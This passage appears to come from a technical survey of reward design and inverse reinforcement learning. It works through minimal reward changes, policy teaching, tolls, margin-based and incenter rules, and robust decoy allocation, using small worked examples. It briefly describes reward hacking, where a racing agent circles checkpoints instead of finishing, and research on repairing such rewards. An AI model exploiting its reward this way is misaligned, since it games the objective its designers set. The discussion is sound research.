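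The algorithms require rewards that can take any value. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, finding one that satisfies a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard. A designer can also combine the constraints from several environments to look for one reward that works in all of them, but such a reward may not exist even if each environment has one that works there. For example, suppose the target is action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2, and rewards depend only on the state. In an environment where action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", the target keeps the agent in state 1, so state 1 must have the higher reward. In an environment where the meanings are reversed, state 2 must have the higher reward.

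Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each experimental setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew and as the policies in them became less alike. It was higher when acceptable policies were allowed to differ in value, as long as each had a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

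They also tested a designed reward on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, quickly found one of two acceptable policies that were very cautious near the fire. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. This is weak evidence that designed rewards speed up learning in general, because the designed reward was calculated from policies that already specified the right action in every square.

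### Replies to the counterexamples

Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be the full set of optimal policies if and only if it consists of every policy, including randomized ones, that chooses only from a list of allowed actions for each state. The grid task fails this condition because its four policies together allow every direction in every square, but the set leaves out policies that mix directions.

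They prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies, because agents in complex environments seldom find the optimum and the reward has to rank the policies they do find. Markov rewards cannot express many common tasks defined this way. If a designer has several objectives, a Markov reward can express only a fixed weighted sum of them, so it cannot express the aim of maximizing whichever objective is doing worst. If the task is to remain *able* to return to the starting state, a Markov reward can express it in any one known environment, but no single reward does so in all of them. These results matter less to a designer who has a single deterministic target and knows the environment.

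Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences over histories instead of policies. They prove that these preferences can be represented by a Markov reward, with a discount that can vary from step to step, exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The fifth requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a preference but never reverse it. The two-action task violates the fifth axiom because the better action in the second state depends on which action the agent took in the first.

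One remedy is to give the reward memory. If the state includes the direction of the agent's first move, a reward for repeating that direction expresses the grid task. Reward machines do this more generally, using a finite-state machine to track progress through a task. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an ordering of policies that reward machines can induce but Markov rewards cannot. Ordinary reward machines cannot handle tasks that require unlimited counting. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a richer language that can handle them.

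Memory makes the planning problem larger, though. Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that Markov rewards fit well with many existing planning and learning algorithms, which is a reason to try them first.

### Learning from an infeasible programme

When a linear programme has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees a short proof of this, consisting of non-negative weights, one for each constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results cancels all the unknowns and leaves a false statement. In symbols, Gx ≥ h has no solution exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies Gᵀy = 0 and h·y > 0.

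Suppose the target policy is to stay in whichever of two states the agent is in, and rewards depend only on the state. Strict preference for staying requires R₁ − R₂ ≥ 1 and R₂ − R₁ ≥ 1, where the margin of 1 is an arbitrary choice of scale. Adding these constraints with a weight of 1 each gives 0 ≥ 2, so no such reward exists. Both constraints come from the target, so a larger budget would not help. The designer has to reward actions as well as states, or choose another target.

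A budget can also prevent the designer from making the target optimal. Take the original rewards of 4, 0, 3 and 0, and the original target of moving to state 2 and staying there. Suppose the designer can add payments p₁ and p₂ for being in states 1 and 2 but, as in Zhang and Parkes's model, cannot impose fines and has a spending limit, here 4. An agent that starts in state 1 and follows the target collects p₁ + p₂ in discounted payments, so this sum cannot exceed 4. The condition b + c ≥ 2a becomes p₂ − p₁ ≥ 5, which is impossible within this limit.

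| Constraint | Weight | Way to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| p₂ − p₁ ≥ 5 (leaving state 1 must pay) | 1 | Change the target |
| p₁ ≥ 0 (no fines in state 1) | 2 | Allow fines |
| −p₁ − p₂ ≥ −4 (spending limit) | 1 | Raise the budget |

The weighted sum is 0 ≥ 1, which is a contradiction. The designer must raise the budget by at least 1 to remove it through the budget alone. A budget of exactly 5 leaves a tie, and any larger budget makes the target strictly inducible. Because the second constraint has weight 2, a fine of 0.5 would also remove the contradiction. With that fine in state 1 and a payment of 4.5 in state 2, the net cost is 4 and the agent is indifferent. A slightly larger fine makes the agent prefer the target.

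For sets of policies, the certificate is geometric. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) considers a slightly looser task, in which acceptable policies must reach a threshold of total reward and unacceptable ones must fall below it. A suitable reward exists exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones'. In the two-action task, the acceptable pair's occupancy measures have the same midpoint as the unacceptable pair's, so no single reward can separate the pairs.

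Miura solves this by using several rewards, each with its own minimum. With a discount factor of 0.9 and alternating states, the discounted number of times the agent uses action 2 is about 4.7 or 5.3 under the acceptable policies, and 0 or 10 under the others. One reward can require a discounted count of at least 2 and another a count of at most 8, which leaves only the acceptable policies.

An infeasible programme can have more than one certificate of infeasibility, so the designer has to solve the programme again after relaxing a constraint, in case another conflict remains.

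## Changing an existing reward as little as possible

When a target is feasible, infinitely many rewards usually make it optimal, so the designer has to choose one. Often the designer already has a reward that works well in most respects and would rather correct it than start again. The minimal-perturbation problem is to find the reward in the compatible set that is closest to this existing reward, called the reference. For an MDP with reference reward r̂ and target policy π, this means minimizing ‖r − r̂‖, under a distance measure the designer picks, over all rewards r and values v that satisfy the equations and inequalities of the inverse MDP. According to Chan and colleagues, this is the most common objective in work that requires the target to be exactly optimal. In estimation, the reference is a prior guess at the agent's reward, like the life expectancies in the liver study. In design,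 it is the reward the agent currently receives, and the distance represents the cost or risk of changing it.

### Three measures of distance

To measure how much the reward has changed, the designer can add up the sizes of all the changes (the L1 distance), take the size of the largest change (the L∞ distance), or add up the squares of the changes (the squared L2 distance).

Minimizing the total absolute change or the largest change gives a linear programme. Absolute values are not linear, so Ahuja and Orlin use the standard trick of writing each change as an increase minus a decrease, r − r̂ = α − β, with neither α nor β negative. The size of the change is then α + β, because if both were positive, reducing them equally would give the same change with a smaller sum. To minimize the largest change, one adds a variable z, requires α + β ≤ z for every reward, and minimizes z. With squared changes,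 the constraints stay linear but the objective is quadratic, so the problem is a convex quadratic programme. Standard software solves these too, and the solution is always unique.

In the two-state example, the reference rewards are a = 4 for staying in state 1, b = 0 for moving out of it, c = 3 for staying in state 2 and d = 0 for moving out of it. The target policy is to move to state 2 and stay there. The reference rewards fail only one of the two conditions, that b + c be at least 2a, and they fall short by 5. Cutting a by 1 narrows this gap by 2, while raising b or c by 1 narrows it by 1. The rates differ because an agent that starts in state 1 and stays there collects a for 2 discounted visits, while the target policy collects b and c for 1 each.

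To minimize the total change, the designer changes only a, which closes the gap fastest, and cuts it by 2.5. To minimize the largest change, the designer lowers a and raises b and c by 1.25 each, since moving all three together closes the gap at a rate of 4. The least-squares solution changes each reward in proportion to how fast it closes the gap, so a, b and c change by about −1.67, +0.83 and +0.83.

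| What is minimized | a | b | c | d | Total change | Largest change | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference reward) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Total change | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Largest change | 2.75 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 4.69 |
| Sum of squares | 2.33 | 0.83 | 3.83 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 4.17 |

All three solutions also satisfy the other condition, 3c ≥ 2d + b. But they all leave the agent indifferent between staying in state 1 and leaving it, because the compatible reward closest to an incompatible one lies on the edge of the compatible set. An indifferent agent might never leave, so the designer has to require a margin. If leaving must be worth 0.1 more than staying, the first solution lowers a to 1.4 instead of 1.5.

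Minimizing the total change tends to alter few rewards, which suits an engineer who has to explain or review each edit. But it can change one reward a lot, and in the example staying in state 1 loses more than half its reward. If staying there is valuable for a reason the target does not capture, the designer might prefer to spread the correction. Minimizing the largest change does that, and it suits a designer who trusts every reward to within some tolerance. But it leaves some rewards undetermined. In the example, d could be anything from −1.25 to 1.25 without affecting the largest change, so the software might alter it for no reason. Least squares is a compromise, and is most natural in estimation, where it corresponds to assuming that the reference contains independent errors of similar size.

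The designer can also give each reward a weight that sets how much a one-unit change to it counts. If the weight on a is more than twice the weight on b or c, the smallest weighted change leaves a alone and adds a total of 5 to b and c, split in any way. Omitting the weights assumes that a one-unit change matters equally for every reward.

### How hard the calculation is

The calculation is small for an MDP. With 20 states and 3 actions, minimizing the total change involves 140 unknowns: an increase and a decrease for each of the 60 rewards, and a value for each state.

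Other forward problems have no such compact list of conditions. Ahuja and Orlin's theorem still applies to them, so an efficient forward solver gives an efficient way to minimize either the total change or the largest change. The theorem relies on the ellipsoid method, which encloses the possible solutions in an ellipsoid and uses each violated inequality to cut away a part that contains no solution. Ahuja and Orlin warned that this method was not yet practical for large problems, and developed faster methods for specific problems.

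In the shortest-path problem with equal weights, for example, minimizing the total change only requires solving the original shortest-path problem. The method lowers the cost of certain roads on the target route and changes nothing else. For the tanker, it cuts the cost of the road from the junction to the refinery from 8 to 5, so that the bypass costs 10, the same as the route through the town. The council's toll of 3 is a change of the same size, but an increase. On a network with many rival routes, a subsidy can be a smaller change than tolls, because it lowers the target route's cost relative to all of them at once.

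To minimize the largest change, Ahuja and Orlin reverse the roads on the target route, make their costs negative, and find the cycle with the lowest average cost per road. The tanker's cycle goes out through the town at a cost of 4 + 6 and returns along the bypass at a cost of −8 − 5. The total is −3 over four roads, an average of −0.75. The largest change therefore has to be at least 0.75, and a toll of 0.75 on each of the two town roads with a subsidy of 0.75 on each of the two bypass roads achieves this minimum. With unequal weights, the total-change problem becomes a minimum-cost flow problem, for which fast algorithms also exist.

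The theorem does not cover forward problems that are hard to solve. For linear programmes in which some decisions must be whole numbers, Buchheim and Duer report that deciding whether a change of a given size is enough is coNP-complete. Roughly, a "no" answer has a short proof, but a "yes" may not, because it means that no alternative beats the target. The practical approach is again to add inequalities as needed. Chan and colleagues describe an algorithm by Wang (2009) that alternates between adjusting the objective and solving the forward problem to find a decision that still beats the target. Bodur and colleagues (2022) sped this up by searching for such decisions close to the target first.

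The measure of distance can also affect the difficulty when the designer would accept any of several targets. *Subset-Constrained Inverse Matroid Optimization* (2025) considers problems such as choosing the cheapest set of links that connects a network. Finding the smallest total change that makes one of several acceptable sets optimal is NP-hard.

### Paying an agent to follow a policy

In policy teaching, an interested party adds incentives to an agent's existing reward. Zhang and Parkes give the examples of a teacher who wants students to study well and an online shop that wants customers to write reviews. The party cannot replace the agent's reward, and its incentives have to be on the same scale as that reward. As Zhang and Parkes point out, a five-dollar discount will not persuade anyone to buy a car.

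When the party knows the agent's reward R, Zhang and Parkes find the payments Δ(s), one for each state, with a linear programme. It minimizes V_Δ(start) subject to four requirements:

- under R + Δ, the agent prefers the target policy by at least ε in every state;
- V_Δ(s) = Δ(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V_Δ(s′) for every s;
- V_Δ(start) ≤ D_max, the budget;
- Δ(s) ≥ 0 for every s, so there are no punishments.

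V_Δ(start) is the expected discounted total of the payments to an agent that begins in the start state and follows the target policy. It differs from a distance between rewards because a payment adds more to the total in a state the policy visits often, and nothing in a state it never reaches. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, kept a linear programme for known rewards and extended the approach to targets that specify only part of a policy. Both papers also deal with unknown rewards, which require trial and error.

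In the two-state example, with the agent starting in state 1, the smallest discounted total of bonuses that makes the target policy optimal is 5, the break-even budget from the previous section. The agent can collect 8 by staying in state 1 and ignoring the bonuses, whereas the target policy earns only 3 without them, so the bonuses must add at least 5. A bonus of 5 for every step spent in state 2 adds exactly that amount, since its discounted total is 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 5.

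The same argument gives the minimum for any MDP if bonuses can depend on actions. Let v* be the values of the states under the agent's best policy before any payments. In each state s, the party pays the agent

v*(s) − r(s, π(s)) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) v*(s′)

for taking the target action. This is what the agent gives up by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. The payments make the target policy exactly as good as the agent's old best policy, so their expected total equals the loss from switching. In the example, v* is 8 in state 1 and 6 in state 2. The party pays 8 − 0 − 3 = 5 for the move and 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 for staying in state 2.

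This single payment of 5 has the same discounted cost as paying 5 at every step in state 2 forever, but only under the agent's discount factor. If the party discounts its own spending by a factor of 0.9 per step, the endless payments cost it 45, so paying once for the move would be much cheaper.

The answer is different if fines are allowed. A fine of just over 2.5 for staying in state 1 makes the agent leave, so the party never has to collect it. The fine costs the party nothing, but it lowers the agent's best total from 8 to 3, whereas the bonus keeps it at 8. A student or a customer might quit under this arrangement. An artificial agent that receives its reward as a number in software cannot quit, and paying it costs nothing, so the designer has little reason to minimize payments and can use whichever measure best protects the useful parts of the reference.

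Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, compared fines and bonuses for several agents with the same target policy but different rewards. They measured the size of the changes to the rewards by the square root of the sum of their squares. Personalized incentives can cause resentment, because an agent that already likes the target gets no bonus while another does, so Gan and colleagues looked for schemes in which no agent would prefer another's incentives. Fines always make this possible. If every reward lies between −h and h, a fine of more than 2h/(1 − γ) for each wrong action works for all the agents. In the two-state example this fine would be over 16, while 2.5 is enough for an agent whose reward the designer knows. Bonuses alone can fail when the agents have different discount factors. Gan and colleagues also note that tampering with an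 agent's reward to make it follow a harmful policy is technically almost the same problem.

Finding incentives is harder when the party has no specific target policy and wants whichever policy is worth most to it. According to Zhang and Parkes, this problem is NP-hard.

### Tolls and travel discounts

When each driver takes the quickest route, traffic is often slower on average than in the best pattern a central planner could arrange. Ahuja and Orlin describe choosing tolls to close this gap as a minimal-perturbation problem, in which the planner minimizes either the sum of the tolls on all the roads or the highest toll on any road.

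Both objectives count the posted tolls, including those that nobody pays. In their fuller account of toll design for hazardous materials, Chan and colleagues instead minimize the tolls that the carrier pays on the target routes. In the tanker example this minimum is zero, because the driver avoids any toll on the town roads by taking the bypass. On a busier network it can be positive, since a road that one truck should avoid may be the right road for another. *Minimal-revenue congestion pricing part I* (Dial, 1999) has a similar aim. Its algorithm finds, among the tolls that minimize average travel time, those with the lowest average toll per trip. It assumes that all trips start from one place and that all travellers value their time equally. *Minimal-revenue congestion pricing Part II* (Dial, 2000) extends the approach to many starting points.

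The collected toll corresponds to Zhang and Parkes's expected payment, and the sum of posted tolls corresponds to the total change in a reward. A designer who confuses expected payment with total change may limit incentives that would never have been paid out.

Tolls and policy teaching both assume that people choose the best option without fail. Wu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Advancement*, worked with a less reliable agent, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). They set the discount factor to 1 and, unlike the entropy-regularized model in the previous section, left future entropy bonuses out of Q. To make such an agent follow a target policy π, the designer has to change the Q-values by

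ΔQ(s, a) = log π(a | s) − Q₀(s, a) + β(s),

where Q₀ is the value of the action under the original rewards if the agent follows π afterwards, and β(s) can be any number. The first two terms replace the agent's preferences with the ones that the target requires. The last adds the same amount to every action in a state, which does not affect the choice there.

Suppose a passenger can choose between two routes worth 4 and 1, and the operator wants an even split. It could add 3 to the second route, add 1 to the first and 4 to the second, or subtract 3 from the first. Each change works because the second route gains 3 more than the first. If the passenger were a perfect optimizer, an even split would depend on how they break ties, and a relative gain of slightly more than 3 would send everyone to the second route. An agent that chooses probabilistically responds gradually, but the designer has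 to get the differences exactly right and can otherwise vary only β.

Wu, Li and colleagues use that freedom to minimize the expected added reward. They need a lower limit on each change, because otherwise they could keep reducing the added reward by making every option worse, for example by raising bus fares indefinitely. With lower and upper limits, value iteration, a standard method, finds the smallest permitted β or shows that no solution exists. A second step divides each added reward among the things the operator can change, starting with whichever gives passengers the most benefit for its cost.

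Wu, Li and colleagues applied the method to six months of public transport records from Shenzhen in 2016. Two neighbouring stations, Mei Cun and Shang Mei Lin, had very unequal numbers of passengers, and the target was for 75% of their combined passengers to pass through Shang Mei Lin in every 15-minute period. The required incentives varied over the day, which suggests that a fixed discount would not work. But the researchers calculated these incentives from a model fitted to past trips and did not report offering them to passengers, so the study is better evidence that the incentives can be calculated than that they would work.

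### Is a small change a good change?

A small change in reward can completely change what an agent does. In the two-state example, with the other rewards unchanged, an agent that gets 1.51 for staying in state 1 stays there for ever, while one that gets 1.49 leaves at once. Multiplying every reward by 100 is a much larger change, but it does not affect the agent's choices.

Keeping the new reward close to the old one limits how badly the new behaviour can score under the old reward. If no reward changes by more than δ, no policy's total changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). A policy that is optimal under the new reward therefore scores at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the old optimum under the old reward. With δ = 1.25 and γ = 0.5, this limit is 5, which is what the agent loses by switching from 8 to 3. The guarantee weakens quickly for agents that look further ahead. At γ = 0.99, the same δ allows a loss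 of up to 250.

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) address this concern in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* by looking for a small change to the reward after which the agent's policy is both acceptable and good under the original reward. With only one target policy, the score under the original reward is 3 however the designer induces that policy, so the score matters only when the designer can choose between targets.

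The designer may want a large change in behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a human-written reward that an agent exploits. For example, a racing agent circles through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes. Such a reward can produce very bad behaviour even if only a few of its entries are wrong. People compare pairs of trajectories, one from the trained agent and one from a reference policy, such as an older one, and the method learns a correction to the reward from their preferences. It discourages changes where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it tends to lower the reward of the worse trajectory rather than raise that of the better one, on the grounds that most exploited rewards are too high somewhere.

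In the two-state example, that preference would favour cutting the reward for staying in state 1, which is also what the smallest total change does. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. This supports starting from the existing reward, but gives weaker support for minimizing the distance from it, because the method also relies on an assumption about which kind of error is likely, and relaxes that assumption as it receives more preferences.

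Distance between rewards is also a flawed measure because potential shaping can change it without changing the optimal policies. For example, the corrected rewards (1.5, 0, 3, 0) lie at a total distance of 2.5 from the reference. One shaping of them gives (−0.5, −4, 3, 2), which has the same optimal policies but lies at a distance of 10.5. Judged by distance, the second correction would seem far more drastic. The minimal-perturbation problem avoids this flaw because shaping any compatible reward gives another compatible reward, and the solver picks the closest one. Shaping the reference does not alter the recommended change either, but it can if the final rewards are constrained, for example to be nonnegative.

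If the target specifies an action for every state, all the rewards that strictly induce it lead to the same behaviour in the environment they were designed for, but they can lead to different behaviour in a new one. Suppose someone adds a third state that the agent can reach only from state 1, with no reward for the move and 4 for each step spent there. Going there is worth 4. With the smallest total change, the target policy is worth only 3, so the agent switches to the new state. The target is worth about 4.67 under least squares and 5.5 when the largest change is minimized, so in both cases the agent keeps to it. Minimizing the total change alters the fewest rewards but is the least robust here, because it makes the old option worse without making the target more attractive.

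## Choosing among the rewards that work

The smallest change that makes a target policy optimal leaves it tied with another policy, so the designer has to require a margin, which is the amount by which the target action beats every other action in long-run value. In the two-state example, a and b are again the rewards for staying in state 1 and moving out of it, and c and d are the same for state 2. The margins are

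(b + c)/2 − a in state 1,
(3c − b)/2 − d in state 2.

Requiring a margin of 0.5 raises the smallest total change from 2.5 to 3 and gives the rewards (1, 0, 3, 0). If the designer instead minimizes the largest change or the sum of squares, each reward has to change by a fifth more than it would without the margin.

A margin of m keeps the target optimal as long as no reward is wrong by more than m(1 − γ)/2. As shown earlier, an error of up to δ in each reward changes any policy's total by at most δ/(1 − γ), and in the worst case it lowers the target's total and raises a rival's by that amount. With a margin of 0.5, rewards can be wrong by up to 0.125 if the discount factor is 0.5, but by only 0.0025 if it is 0.99. A small margin also helps little when the agent makes mistakes. If the agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q), and moving is worth 0.5 more than staying, it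 still stays about 38% of the time.

A wider margin moves the reward further from the reference. A designer who has no reference, or does not trust it, can instead look for a reward far from the boundary of the compatible set.

### Rules for picking an interior reward

In the variant of Ng and Russell's maximum-margin programme that Chan and colleagues give, one maximizes

Σ [Q(s, π(s)) − max Q(s, a)] − κ Σ |r|

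over the compatible rewards. The first sum runs over the states, and the maximum in each state covers every action except the target. The second sum is an L1 penalty, which favours small and simple rewards, and κ sets its strength. Doubling every reward doubles both the margins and the penalty, so the designer also has to cap the rewards. Without a cap, the best reward would be either zero or infinitely large.

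In the two-state example, the two margins add up to 2c − a − d. Suppose every reward must lie between −1 and 1. If κ is below 1, the rule sets c to 1, a and d to −1, and b to 0. If κ is between 1 and 2, it sets c to 1 and the others to 0, so the agent is rewarded only for staying in state 2. If κ is above 2, the rule returns the zero reward. The rule guarantees a large total margin for a given penalty, but a wide margin in one state can make up for a tie in another.

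A designer can instead maximize the smallest margin across states. If rewards can range from −h to h and depend on both the state and the action, one solution is to give h for each target action and −h for every other action. This gives a margin of 2h in every state, and no reward does better. To see why, consider the state where the target policy has its lowest value, m. Any other action there receives at least −h now and at least γm later, so the margin is at most (1 − γ)m + h. Since m cannot exceed h/(1 − γ), the margin cannot exceed 2h. But this reward only restates the policy, so maximizing the smallest margin is more useful when the designer limits the reward to a few states or features.

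A margin in value also ignores the fact that some margins are more sensitive than others to errors in the rewards. Scroccaro, Atasoy and Esfahani (2025), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, propose a rule that allows for this. Their incenter is the objective that makes the widest possible angle with the boundary of the compatible set. Stated for rewards, with each condition written as g·r ≥ 0, the rule is to minimize

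‖r‖ subject to g·r ≥ ‖g‖ for every condition g,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary (L2) length of a vector. The constraints keep r at a distance of at least 1 from every boundary, and the shortest such r is the most central for its size. This is a convex problem, and it has a solution whenever the compatible set has an interior.

For the feed prices, the compatible set is a wedge 45 degrees wide, and the incenter is the line down its middle, where grain costs about 1.15 times as much as beans. In the two-state example, the incenter is about (−0.67, 0.12, 0.99, −0.44), 51 degrees from both boundaries. Among rewards of equal length, the incenter has the largest stability radius in Ahuja and Orlin's sense, so it tolerates the largest error before the target stops being optimal. In estimation, where each boundary comes from an observed decision, Scroccaro and colleagues describe the incenter as the objective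 most robust to disturbances in the data.

The incenter is an alternative to the circumcenter, which Besbes and colleagues proposed in 2023. The circumcenter is the objective whose largest angle to any compatible objective is as small as possible. It minimizes the worst-case regret, which is the loss, measured by the true objective, from acting on the chosen one. This guarantee matters in estimation, where the true objective could be any member of the compatible set. It doesn't help a designer who writes the agent's reward, because there is no separate true objective to measure regret against.

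The circumcenter has other drawbacks for design. Scroccaro and colleagues prove that even finding the compatible objective furthest from a given candidate is NP-hard. The circumcenter can also lie on the boundary of the compatible set, where the target behaviour only ties for optimal, just as the centre of the smallest circle around a long, flat triangle lies on the triangle's longest side.

A further problem arises in MDPs if the designer can choose any reward for each state-action pair. The compatible set then contains rewards under which all policies tie, such as (0.5, 1, 0, −0.5), which is a potential shaping of the zero reward. The negative of this reward is compatible for the same reason. Any reward the designer picks makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with one of the two, so the smallest possible worst-case angle is 90 degrees, and in the two-state example a range of rewards achieves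 it. The incenter avoids this problem because shaping does not affect the margins, so minimizing the reward vector's length removes unnecessary shaping.

Scroccaro and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing an objective in a simulation. An expert made six yes-or-no choices subject to four constraints, and each method tried to recover the expert's costs from up to 100 examples. The incenter and two variants based on ellipsoids came closest to the true costs and best predicted the expert's choices in new problems. The incenter took 98 seconds, the ellipsoidal variants 915 and 1,345 seconds, and the circumcenter 1,323 seconds. Accepting any compatible objective took 69 seconds but gave worse predictions. The researchers suggest that the three best methods did well because they choose objectives away from the boundary of the compatible set.

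Their programme can also minimize the distance from a prior estimate instead of the length of the objective, which makes it the minimal-perturbation problem with a margin. The required margin can differ between alternatives, so a designer could demand a wider margin over dangerous actions than over harmless ones.

Lazzati and Metelli's centroid is the average of all the rewards in a bounded part of the compatible set. A policy's long-run reward is linear in the reward function, so its long-run reward under the centroid equals its average across those candidates. A policy that is optimal for the centroid therefore has the highest average, which is useful if one of the candidates is the true reward and nobody knows which. The centroid depends on how one bounds the set. If each value v in the recipe for compatible rewards ranges evenly from −1 to 1 and each loss k from 0 to 1, the centroid is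 (−0.5, 0, 0, −0.5), which penalizes each unwanted action.

The table compares the rules in the two-state example, with each reward scaled so that its largest entry has size 1. The maximum-margin row uses a κ between 1 and 2.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Margin in state 1 | Margin in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total change with a margin | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| Maximum margin with L1 penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
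| Largest smallest margin | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Incenter | −0.67 | 0.12 | 1 | −0.44 | 1.23 | 1.88 |
| Centroid | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A perfect optimizer behaves the same way under all five rewards. The reward closest to the reference has by far the smallest margin in state 1, so preserving an existing reward makes the design less robust. The incenter and maximizing the smallest margin are probably the most useful rules for design, because they protect the target behaviour against errors. The circumcenter and the centroid hedge against uncertainty about which reward is true.

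### When the designer is wrong about the agent

Wu and colleagues, who studied the network defender with decoys, apply the idea of an interior point to a designer with a limited budget. The defender can add nonnegative rewards at a few sites, as long as their total stays within the budget. The defender wants the attacker to visit these sites as much as possible but has no fixed target policy, so any policy that gives the defender the highest payoff is acceptable.

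A standard solution can fail in three ways. When several policies are equally good for the attacker, it may choose one that is worse for the defender. The attacker may also value a decoy slightly more or less than the defender intended, and even a tiny error can greatly worsen the defender's outcome by changing which policy is best for the attacker. Finally, the attacker may be boundedly rational, meaning it does not always find the best policy.

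To guard against these failures, Wu and colleagues look for an "optimal interior-point allocation". Each policy has a region of allocations that make it optimal for the attacker. An allocation is an interior point of this region if, for some c > 0, the policy stays optimal after any changes to the decoy rewards whose sizes add up to at most c. They call the largest such c the margin, but "tolerance" is clearer here because c measures error in the rewards, not a difference in long-run value. An interior point is called optimal if its policy is one of the best for the defender.

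Ties do no harm at such an allocation. Suppose the policy tied with another that visits the decoys less. Lowering every decoy's reward by the same tiny amount would reduce the first policy's value more than the second's, so the first would no longer be optimal, and the allocation could not have been an interior point. The definition also guarantees the defender the best payoff when the attacker misperceives the decoys, as long as the errors add up to less than the tolerance.

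If the attacker is boundedly rational, the guarantee depends on b, the gap between the attacker's best total and the total from its best suboptimal deterministic policy. If the attacker may choose any policy within δ of its best total, the defender keeps at least a fraction 1 − δ/b of the best payoff. This holds because the attacker's behaviour can be treated as a mixture of deterministic policies. Each suboptimal policy falls at least b short of the best total, so together they can make up at most δ/b of the mixture.

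If the attacker's objective includes an entropy bonus of strength λ, the guaranteed fraction is

1 − 2λ log|A| / (b(1 − γ)),

where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, b = 1 and λ = 0.001, the defender keeps at least 94% of the best payoff. At λ = 0.02, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

Such an allocation exists exactly when the defender can get the best payoff without using the whole budget, which is also the condition given earlier for the result not to depend on how the attacker breaks ties. The defender can use the remainder to raise every decoy's reward a little, which favours the policies that visit decoys most. Wu and colleagues also prove that if any optimal allocation is safe against ties, an optimal interior-point allocation exists. A defender who finds none therefore cannot get the best payoff without relying on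 the attacker to break ties favourably.

These guarantees require the designer to care only about the sites where it can add rewards. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the designer wants the agent to pass through one cell of a grid but can place a reward only in another. Two routes lead to the reward, and only one passes through the desired cell. The agent is indifferent between them however large the reward is, so an interior-point allocation does not help. In cases like this, the agent's full reward, including the entries the designer cannot change, must be an interior point. Wu and colleagues leave open exactly when the designer can achieve this. Many reward designers will face this problem because they often cannot directly reward the outcome they care about.

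### Computing a robust allocation

The method first finds the defender's best payoff. It then searches for an allocation and a policy that achieve this payoff with the largest possible tolerance c. Checking the policy at the allocations where a single decoy's reward is higher or lower by c is enough, because every permitted error is a weighted average of these changes and the set of allocations that make the policy optimal is convex. Three decoys require six checks.

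Each check needs a set of state values as its certificate, as in the inverse MDP. Since the policy is unknown, complementary slackness becomes an either-or condition. For each action, either the policy never takes it or its Bellman inequality is an equality. Wu and colleagues express these conditions with yes-or-no variables, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear programme. If the designer already has a target policy, the either-or conditions disappear and an ordinary linear programme is enough.

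They tested the method on two grids and a small network attack graph, each with a budget of 4. On the grids, the attacker moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. They compared the most tolerant allocation with a standard one, an optimal allocation returned by the solver. The table gives the defender's payoff against two kinds of attacker. The first picks the policy that is worst for the defender among those within a millionth of the attacker's own optimum. The second has an entropy bonus of strength 0.01.

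| | 6×6 grid | 10×10 grid | Attack graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible payoff | 0.433 | 0.495 | 0.655 |
| Near-ties, standard allocation | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.248 |
| Near-ties, robust allocation | 0.432 | 0.495 | 0.655 |
| Entropy bonus, standard allocation | 0.335 | 0.484 | 0.446 |
| Entropy bonus, robust allocation | 0.429 | 0.489 | 0.655 |
| Tolerance of the robust allocation | 0.087 | 0.061 | 1.333 |

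The robust allocation makes a large difference on the attack graph and almost none on the 10×10 grid, where the standard allocation may already be an interior point. The results show that letting the solver choose among optimal solutions is risky, but three small environments are not enough to establish how often it causes problems. The robust allocation also uses more of the budget. On the attack graph, it uses the whole budget of 4, while the standard one uses about 1.2.

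The robust allocation also fails when the attacker makes mistakes often enough. Against an attacker with an entropy bonus of strength 0.1 on the 10×10 grid, it earns the defender 0.001, while an allocation designed for that attacker earns 0.194. A designer who expects frequent mistakes should model them directly, as Wu, Li and colleagues did for bus and train passengers.

Wu and colleagues found the largest tolerance by testing one value after another, usually in 10 to 20 steps. On a laptop, each step took between 0.2 and 354 seconds for the 6×6 grid and between 1.9 and 85 seconds for the larger grid, so computation time does not depend on size alone.

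### Rewards that are easy to learn from

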